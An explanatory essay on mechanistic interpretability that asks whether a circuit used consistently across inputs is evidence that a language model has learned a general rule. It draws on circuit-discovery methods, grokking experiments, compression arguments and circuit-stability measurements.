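# Is a Consistently Localized Mechanism Evidence of Genuine Generalization?

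## What do "localized", "consistent" and "genuine generalization" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of the work concerns language models. Researchers often report that a model uses the same small set of internal parts on every example of a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Some take this as a sign that the model has learned a general rule for the task instead of memorizing answers.

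Whether a consistently localized mechanism is evidence of genuine generalization depends a good deal on what those terms mean, and they are used loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. "Localized" and "consistent" have the same problem.

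### The transformer, briefly

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector at "gave" can come to hold information about who did the giving. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all "components".

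A component does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its own output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector and the terms in the sum are what the heads and the MLP block of each layer have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since everything is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still present in the total at layer 11, unless something in between has cancelled it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the consequence as "virtual weights": multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one, and the product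 gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in the gap.

Any component can influence any later one, so the architecture alone shows almost nothing about which parts do a particular job. Researchers have to find out by experiment.

### Circuits, and how researchers find them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. A much-studied example is the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model ranked the indirect object above the other name 99.3 percent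 of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 heads. On their account, the heads together find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Whether this set of heads is small depends on how they are counted. They make up 18 percent of the model's 144 heads, but 1.1 percent of the total if each head is counted separately at every token position.

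The basic tool for this kind of work is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) distinguishes three common replacements for that contribution: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a baseline. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the grammar.

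Activation patching takes the replacement value from one specific other input, which makes the test more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved Louvre value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. If the saved value comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the same procedure locates where the model stores the language of the text. A patching result therefore always concerns the *difference* between two prompts, and the test can't detect any mechanism that treats both prompts alike.

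The direction of the patch matters too. Putting activity from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary, since the behaviour should break. Going the other way, from the normal run into the altered one, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. For a set of components S, Barez and colleagues turn the two ideas into scores:

- Necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)
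- Sufficiency = performance with everything outside S ablated ÷ performance of the intact model

A raw necessity score can mislead because removing any sizeable part of a network does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore measure how much more damage ablating a circuit does than ablating a random set with the same number and mix of components.

Faithfulness, the last standard term, has two meanings. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 for the whole model. With all other heads knocked out, the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87 percent of the whole model's performance. However, they left the MLP blocks running, and the model could not do the task when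 they knocked out every MLP block after the first, so the circuit's 26 heads do not really work alone. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter usage, in which a faithful circuit must be both necessary and sufficient. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

### Readable, causal, editable

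Suppose a simple classifier can predict, from the activity in one layer of a chatbot, whether the chatbot will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues use this case to separate kinds of evidence that refusal is "localized" in that layer. The classifier shows that information about refusal is *readable* there, but not that the layer helps produce refusals, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activity and the refusal.

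If changing the layer's activity changes how often the model refuses, the evidence is stronger, because refusal then causally depends on that layer, at least under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues caution that even this does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt.

In a practical sense, a behaviour is localized if a developer can *edit* it by changing a few of the model's weights. The right place to edit may not be the place a causal test identified. Barez and colleagues note that identifying and validating a mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control over the behaviour. Successful control does not identify the mechanism either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changed the model's answer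 by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

When discussing generalization, it is best to use "localized" without qualification only for a computation that depends causally on a small, identifiable part of the model. A claim about which rule a model follows is a claim about what produces its answers, and information that can be read from the model may play no part in producing them.

### The same parts, but the same across what?

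"Consistent" is similarly ambiguous. In the argument about general rules, it means consistency across inputs, with the same parts carrying out a task on every example. To measure this, Li and Subramani took the 10 percent of components with the highest estimated importance for each of 1,000 examples as that example's circuit. They defined the task circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits, then calculated how much of each example's circuit fell inside it. Under one method of estimating importance, the median share across models and tasks was 88.6 percent when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9 percent when they were single neurons. Measured consistency therefore depends heavily on grain, the size of the components.

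Consistency across repeated analyses is a different property, and it depends partly on the researcher's tools. To test it, researchers keep the model and task fixed and rerun the discovery procedure with other examples, settings or methods. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in different but equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit. Li and Subramani compared two discovery methods on the same models and tasks and found that, on average, only 23 percent of the components that at least one method selected appeared in both circuits.

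Disagreement of this sort doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes in several ways, because many different subgraphs seem able to serve as the circuit for a single computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a simple copying task, in which the model must produce D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and ran each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure between bands and between runs. Yet circuits from one band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

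Finally, a researcher may ask whether two models trained separately, from different random starting weights, solve the task the same way. Head 9 of layer 9 in one model has no inherent correspondence to head 9 of layer 9 in the other, so the researcher has to compare the roles that components play rather than their positions. Barez and colleagues call it weak universality when separate models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns, and strong universality when their internal representations converge as well; they find better support for the weak form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that an interpretation, meaning a human-readable description of what a circuit does, does not determine a unique circuit, so two networks can fit the same description with different components.

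These properties vary independently. A model might use the same heads on every input, even though each rerun of the discovery algorithm selects somewhat different connections. A model from another training run might also perform the same task with a quite different arrangement of components. Unless stated otherwise, "consistent" means consistent across inputs.

### Getting it right, and getting it right for the right reason

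Generalization has a behavioural side and a mechanistic side. Behaviourally, a model generalizes if it handles out-of-distribution inputs correctly, meaning inputs that differ systematically from its training data. New sentences built from templates seen in training are a much weaker test, since whatever worked on the old sentences will probably work on the new ones.

The mechanistic side of generalization concerns how the model arrives at its answers. The model may use a principled computation, which is a procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs. Alternatively, it may recall stored answers or use heuristics, which are rules that work on many inputs without computing the relation that defines the task. Generalization is *genuine* when the model succeeds on unfamiliar inputs because it computes that relation.

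Because any test set is finite, a heuristic can agree with the principled answer on all of it. In the name-completion task, "output the name that occurs only once" picks out the indirect object in all 15 templates, even though the task is defined by who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote passages in which both names occur twice. John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of these cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence was not itself the problem.

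That is fairly good evidence that the model uses a heuristic. But the model still chose correctly about three times in four, even though a strict version of the rule would have left it with no name to output, so something outside the three-step account must be helping. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens on these passages.

Conversely, a network could contain a sound procedure and still give wrong answers, because its output is a sum and other components can outweigh the procedure's contribution. GPT-2 small has heads that consistently lower the correct name's score, though on ordinary sentences their effect is too small to change the answer.

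Interventions can sometimes reveal which kind of computation a model uses, but behaviour on familiar inputs cannot. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a synthetic task with two cues. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table of token pairs. Both methods can produce correct answers, but only copying can extend to new pairs. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that copying and table lookup relied on different groups of components.

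### Marr's levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels, which interpretability researchers have adopted. The computational level specifies which outputs the system produces for which inputs. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical or structural parts that carry it out. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) place the aim of mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, between the raw numbers inside a network and its observable behaviour.

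For the name task, the computational description is "output the indirect object". The algorithmic one is "find the names, drop the duplicate, output the rest". The implementational one is a list of 26 heads and their connections. (Usage varies here as well: *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reserves the implementational level for hardware and considers it largely irrelevant to interpretability.)

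Localization and consistency are facts about implementation, while genuine generalization is a fact about the algorithm and the function it computes. Evidence at one of these levels is not automatically evidence at another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats matching outputs as a necessary condition for a circuit to match the model's algorithm, but matching outputs do not establish that the algorithms match. The paper adds that no unified framework yet exists for measuring agreement at the algorithmic level, and that the closest available proxy requires too much computation to be practical.

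### A network with two paths

A function causes the most trouble for ablation when a network implements it more than once. Redundancy means that several copies of the same structure perform the same function. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that structurally different parts perform the same function, at least under some conditions.

A toy network illustrates the difference. It is trained to double numbers, using only the numbers 1 to 10 as inputs. It has two paths, A and B, and outputs the larger of their two values. Ablating a path sets its value to 0. In the redundant version, both paths add the input to itself. In the degenerate version, path A adds the input to itself, while path B looks up the answer in a table that covers 1 to 10 and returns 0 for anything else.

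| Intervention | Redundant, input 3 | Redundant, input 12 | Degenerate, input 3 | Degenerate, input 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Remove A | 6 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove B | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On input 3, removing either path alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the function. Each path has a necessity score of 1 − 6/6 = 0 and a sufficiency score of 6/6 = 1. A researcher who ablates components one at a time would conclude that neither path matters. Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an OR gate and point out that only patching in the restoring direction, from the normal run into the altered one, reveals both branches. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* concludes more generally that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts a researcher has tried.

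Faithfulness does not catch the problem either. Path A alone outputs 6, as the full network does, so a report naming A as "the circuit" would get a perfect faithfulness score while missing half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues introduced another criterion for this situation, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts are removed from both. Without A, the supposed circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 6, and this difference reveals the missing path. The drawback is that a full check must test every subset of the circuit, which means about 67 million subsets for a circuit of 26 heads.

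The last column of the table matters most for generalization. On the training range, the two versions of the network produce the same outputs, even under every ablation. At 12, which is outside that range, the degenerate version depends entirely on path A. An ablation study that used only familiar inputs would therefore have given path A a necessity score of zero, even though it is the only part of that network that can handle an unfamiliar input.

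### Two claims

L stands for "the model's mechanism for the task is consistently localized" and G for "the model genuinely generalizes on the task". Someone who cites a consistently localized mechanism as evidence of a general rule may mean either of two things.

The *probability claim* is that localization makes generalization more likely: P(G | L) > P(G | not L). Testing it requires comparing how often networks generalize with and without a localized mechanism. Circuit studies seldom provide the rate for networks without one, because they tend to start from a task that the model already performs well.

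The *requirement claim* is that a network can generalize genuinely only if its computation is consistently localized. A single network that generalizes genuinely while its computation is scattered, or differs from case to case, would refute it.

The requirement claim is much stronger than the probability claim. If generalization requires localization, then P(G | not L) is zero, so the probability claim follows as long as some networks generalize and some are not localized. The probability claim does not imply the requirement claim. If 80 of 100 localized networks generalized and 40 of 100 others did, localization would be useful evidence of generalization, but generalization would not require it.

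## Why would a consistently localized mechanism suggest a general rule?

The case for treating localization as a sign of a general rule is essentially an argument about economy:

1. A model has finite capacity, so it cannot hold a separate procedure for every case.
2. A compact procedure that the model uses everywhere compresses the data.
3. Compression favours rules over stored answers.
4. So if the same few parts do the work on every input, they probably implement a rule.

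Experiments on small networks give this argument some striking support, but much of its appeal comes from conflating "compact", "compressed" and "localized", which mean different things.

### Finite capacity

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, illustrates the point about capacity with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. One short procedure works for strings of any length, which is to start with "even" and switch the answer at each 1. Suppose a model instead learns a different algorithm for each length. If the model can hold C bits and each algorithm takes at least s bits, it can cover at most C/s lengths, so it must fail past some length.

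Sun therefore assumes that a circuit is useful only if the model applies it consistently, and tests whether consistency predicts performance. The hope is that examining a circuit could work like formally verifying a program, where a proof covers all inputs without anyone having to check each one.

The parity argument is sound, but it establishes only that generalization requires consistency, since a model that succeeds at every length must be reusing something. Consistency doesn't guarantee generalization, because a model that always answered "even" would be perfectly consistent and wrong half the time. Reuse also doesn't imply localization, since the shared procedure could occupy the whole network.

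The argument also has force only when the model is too small to store every case. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers on random bit strings, which contain no pattern to generalize from. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns instead, much as the argument from economy predicts.

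At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, so it can't store everything. But that limit applies to the training set as a whole. The narrow tasks in circuit studies make up a tiny fraction of it, and a model could still memorize a great many answers to any one of them.

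Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of capacity more directly. They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get unfamiliar ones right. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division (division on a number line that wraps around, like a clock face). Many models with enough capacity to memorize the training set generalized straight away, though they would have memorized it first if capacity alone determined what a model learned first.

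The relative speed of memorizing and generalizing was a better predictor. Song and Ye measured how long models of each size took to generalize and how long they took to memorize an equivalent set of random labels. The size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing correlated closely with the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten datasets), although grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent smaller than predicted.

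The amount of data also seems to matter more than the size of the network. In the modular-arithmetic experiments of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 41 percent more data halved the time to generalization, while doubling the network's width shortened it only by a factor of 1.2. The exact figure for width is uncertain because it is based on only three widths.

### Compression

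The idea that a rule compresses data has a precise form, the minimum description length principle. To describe a dataset D, one can first describe a hypothesis H and then whatever H leaves unexplained. The best hypothesis minimizes the total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L is a length in bits. A table of stored answers leaves nothing unexplained, but its own length grows with every example. A rule has a fixed length however many examples it covers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly describes memorization as the limit at which there is no genuine compression at all.

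According to learning theory, a model that fits its training data well and has a short description can't do very badly on new examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a bound in which a model's expected error is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the model becomes more compressible.

Empirical evidence also supports this. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trained 540 image classifiers on the standard dataset CIFAR-10. They fed each network the data in growing portions and counted the bits needed to encode the labels of each new portion, given what the network had learned so far. They subtracted from this total the bits that the final network needed to encode the same labels. Under certain conditions, this difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.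 The difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training error and test error.

However, Yang and colleagues' theorem covers test examples that come from a random split of the same pool as the training examples. It gives no guarantee about out-of-distribution inputs. A short description might capture an accident of the training sample, which is why *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* calls compression necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding. Heuristics are often very short, such as "output the name that occurs only once," yet GPT-2 small still makes mistakes when both names occur twice.

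Whether a description is short also depends on its language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some bias towards simplicity. A circuit of five attention heads has a short description in a language whose words are attention heads, but may have a long one in another language. A mechanism with a short description in that other language may involve nearly every head in the model.

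### Addition on a circle

The best evidence for the argument from economy comes from a toy model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

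This model had enough capacity to memorize the complete table of answers, so lack of space did not force it to find a rule. The table contains about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 226,000 parameters, and at the low rate of 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in their own small transformers, it could hold about twice as many bits as the table contains.

It found one anyway. The network treats each number as an angle, so that 113 steps make a full turn and the "modulo" part takes care of itself. For a frequency k, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and write $\theta_a$ for the angle $w_k a$, and likewise $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$. The embedding, which is the step that turns each number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to the angle-addition formulas:

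$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The output stage turns the circle back by each candidate answer c, using a third identity:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

The angle on the left equals $w_k(a+b-c)$. Finally, the network adds up the results for five frequencies, so that the score of each candidate is approximately

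$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency. This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's actual scores.

Take 55 + 71. The sum is 126, and the remainder is 13. For c = 13, a + b − c equals 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine is 1. Other candidates may do well at some frequencies but not at all five. With every weight set to 1 for simplicity, the scores of three candidates are:

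| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 21 is practically tied with the right answer. The other frequencies break the tie.

### Separating the rule from the stored answers

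Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's loss (its measure of error) much worse. Deleting everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly harmful to its performance overall. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and removing them made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

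They then used the same ablations to track the rule and the stored answers separately during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rule would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only those five are removed. Removing them should hardly affect the stored answers, which should involve all frequencies about equally, so excluded loss shows how much the network still relies on stored answers.

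Training fell into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learns the training examples without using the key frequencies. Restricted loss stays high.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, which means that the rule is gradually replacing the stored answers. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is still poor.
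- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network sheds what remains of the stored answers, and test loss suddenly drops.

So for thousands of epochs the network contained a growing general circuit and still failed on new pairs, because the stored answers outweighed it.

The mechanism uses only five key frequencies, but 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow one of them, so the circuit takes up most of the MLP block. This supports a link between generalization and *compact description*, but it's poor evidence that generalization goes with *few components*.

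Nor was localization what showed that the network had learned a rule. The trigonometric identities hold for every a and b, and Nanda and colleagues could read them off the weights. That is much stronger evidence than the number of parts involved. (The identities are also not the only way to do it: as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes, networks can learn modular addition by other algorithms, sometimes several in parallel.)

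### Why the rule wins

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. Without it or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why this penalty should favour a general rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows because it has to accommodate each additional training example, while a general circuit already handles new examples with the weights it has.

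To check this, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks in which the trigonometric rule accounted for nearly all of the output. For a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the networks that used the rule did not.

Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should therefore be more efficient than using a rule. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, which they call "ungrokking". Training replaced the rule with stored answers because storing so few answers was more efficient. Compression therefore favours rules only when the data are plentiful relative to the resources the rule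 requires. For a rare task in a language model's training data, the same pressure could favour memorization.

Weight decay favors small weights, which doesn't always mean fewer parts. Suppose a unit needs a total input of 2 from sources that each supply 1. A single weight of 2 incurs a squared penalty of 4, while two weights of 1 incur a total penalty of 2, so in this simple case weight decay favors using two sources over one. Whether it leads to a localized circuit depends on the architecture and the task.

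Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, which suggests that another pressure has a similar effect. Their account also assumes two distinct families of circuits, one general and efficient and the other memorized and inefficient, with nothing in between. They do not expect such a clean division in realistic tasks.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

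*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) gives a better example of a general solution that does use few components. The researchers trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a version of parity. Only three of the 40 bits in each input determined the answer, and the network had to learn their fixed positions. At regular points in training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and recorded how few neurons could reproduce all of the network's predictions.

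Before grokking, this took a large share of the network's neurons. When test accuracy jumped from chance to perfect, the number of neurons fell by orders of magnitude, and the final subnetworks in five runs had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. These neurons had been largely inactive during memorization. Their weights then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights decayed, so a sparse subnetwork replaced a dense one.

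This is close to what the argument from economy predicts. The sizes are also plausible, because eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits by checking each of the 2³ = 8 combinations, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs six. They could only speculate that their networks use these constructions. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the networks learned it, so training favoured a small solution without reaching the smallest one.

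The dense phase involved more than memorization, at least in a related experiment. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition and found that accuracy on test pairs was above chance even before grokking. The networks had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a, because their accuracy matched the share of test pairs that could be solved by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training examples.

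A network can also generalize before its mechanism becomes compact. *MINAR* (2026) follows a network that learns the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The network did well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, using a circuit much larger than its final one. A penalty on the size of the weights then pruned the circuit, and the compact version did not work by itself until around epoch 3,000. Compactness therefore can't have caused the generalization in this case.

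### Principled understanding and the "motley mix"

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop the argument from economy into a philosophical account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models: forming concepts, connecting concepts into facts, and grasping the principles that unify facts. A model reaches the highest level, "principled understanding", when it stops relying on memorized cases and finds a compact circuit that generates the right answers for a whole class of inputs.

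Beckmann and Queloz's main example is modular addition. The network starts with a long list of unconnected facts, such as 55 + 71 = 13, and ends up with one procedure that produces all of them, as well as sums it was never trained on. Beckmann and Queloz connect this to a philosophical tradition that treats understanding as unification, which means bringing many facts under a few principles. On that view, compressing the facts into one procedure is a large part of understanding them, so a compact circuit is more than a symptom of understanding.

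But they don't think large language models usually work like this. The toy network was under constant pressure to discard anything unnecessary. In a large model, they argue, the architecture, the capacity for memorization and the training objective place little limit on how many mechanisms develop. They call the result a "motley mix" of circuits, which run in parallel and jointly produce the output. These circuits vary widely in quality, from verbatim recall through shallow shortcuts to principled procedures.

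They cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter only for specific inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

Parallel mechanisms can also override a sound one. In studies of syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, researchers identified a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible can outweigh that circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. This resembles the middle phase of grokking, except that no cleanup follows.

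If Beckmann and Queloz are right, economy is a weaker guide in large models because a model may generalize through the combined effect of many mechanisms, with no single compact circuit. Even where a compact circuit exists, it may be only one of many contributors.

### The inference as a likelihood ratio

How much should a finding of consistent localization change anyone's mind? Let F be the event that an analysis finds a consistently localized mechanism, and G, as before, that the model genuinely generalizes on the task. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

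$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(F \mid G)}{P(F \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of generalization by this ratio gives the odds after the finding. The finding is therefore evidence for generalization if the ratio is above 1, and it leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

The parity argument bears only on the numerator, because models that generalize have to reuse something and so consistent mechanisms should be common among them. The denominator, which is how common such mechanisms are among models that don't generalize, depends on how those models fail. Stored answers tend to be scattered, which keeps the ratio high, but heuristics can lower it because they can be as compact and consistent as a true rule.

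Here is an example in which *all the numbers are invented*. Suppose that an analysis finds consistent localization in 75 percent of models that generalize, 75 percent of models that use a heuristic, and 15 percent of models that memorize. If 80 percent of the models that fail to generalize are memorizers and the rest use heuristics, the denominator is

$$0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.27$$

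and the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.8. Someone who thought generalization was as likely as not should now put it at 74 percent. That is useful evidence, though far from proof. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Invented scenario | P(F given G) | P(F given not G) | Ratio | Probability of G, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most failing models memorize | 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 74% |
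| 80% of failing models use heuristics | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 54% |
| The method reports a small circuit in 80% of cases where there is none | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Most generalizing models use scattered or duplicated mechanisms | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 53% |

Any one of these changes would make the evidence nearly worthless. They concern different kinds of fact: how models go wrong, how reliable the discovery method is, and how many ways there are to implement a rule.

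The grokking experiments suggest a high ratio in their own setting. In the runs that Merrill and colleagues describe, the network was dense while it failed to generalize and sparse once it succeeded. But the alternative to the rule in those experiments was mostly memorization, the comparison most favourable to localization as evidence. Weight decay also promoted both sparsity and generalization.

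Circuit studies of language models, by contrast, tend to start from tasks that the model already performs well, often on examples that it can't have memorized. Good performance on such examples rules out most of the memorizers before anyone looks for a circuit, which leaves a heuristic as the main rival to a general rule. This is the second row of the table, where finding a localized mechanism adds very little evidence. To tell a rule from a heuristic, researchers need to work out what the mechanism computes, as Nanda and colleagues did, or test the model on inputs where the two would give different answers.

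## Does using the same circuit across inputs predict success on new ones?

Most circuit studies examine only successes, but a few recent ones measure how much a model reuses its circuit across inputs and compare this with its accuracy. They find that the two are correlated across models, kinds of problem and even individual problems. But low reuse predicts failure better than high reuse predicts success, and part of the correlation may come from a common cause, such as the difficulty of the problems.

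### Circuit stability

The measure of reuse that Sun proposes avoids the decision about which components are "in" a circuit. It gives every connection in the model a number, the average amount by which the model's loss rises when an experimenter ablates that connection:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(M_{\setminus e}(x),\, y) - L(M(x),\, y)\,]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on input x, y is the correct answer, $M_{\setminus e}$ is the same model without connection e, and L is the loss. The full list of these numbers is the model's *soft circuit* for the task. (Ablating tens of thousands of connections one at a time would take too long, so Sun estimates the numbers with a gradient-based approximation.)

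To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by importance in each and takes the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model had only four connections, and ablating them raised the loss by 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on short sums and by 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on long ones. Only the top two swap places, so the correlation is 0.8. *Circuit stability* is the average of this correlation over pairs of subtasks, or the lowest such average if there are several ways to divide up the task.

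Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and more than 79,000 connections. The two numbers in each sum had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks and 64 soft circuits. When Sun grouped subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more, they fell into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
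- the second number has a single digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer

Sun argues that a model that had learned addition should treat 8-digit plus 2-digit sums like 2-digit plus 8-digit sums, because the order doesn't change the answer. Gemma-2-2B uses noticeably different circuits for the two. Swapping the numbers also changes its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, and it generally does better with the longer number first.

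This is suggestive, but the number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. Sun did find similar groups with a visualization method that uses no threshold. The rank correlation also counts all 79,000 connections equally, so it may largely reflect the order of connections that hardly matter.

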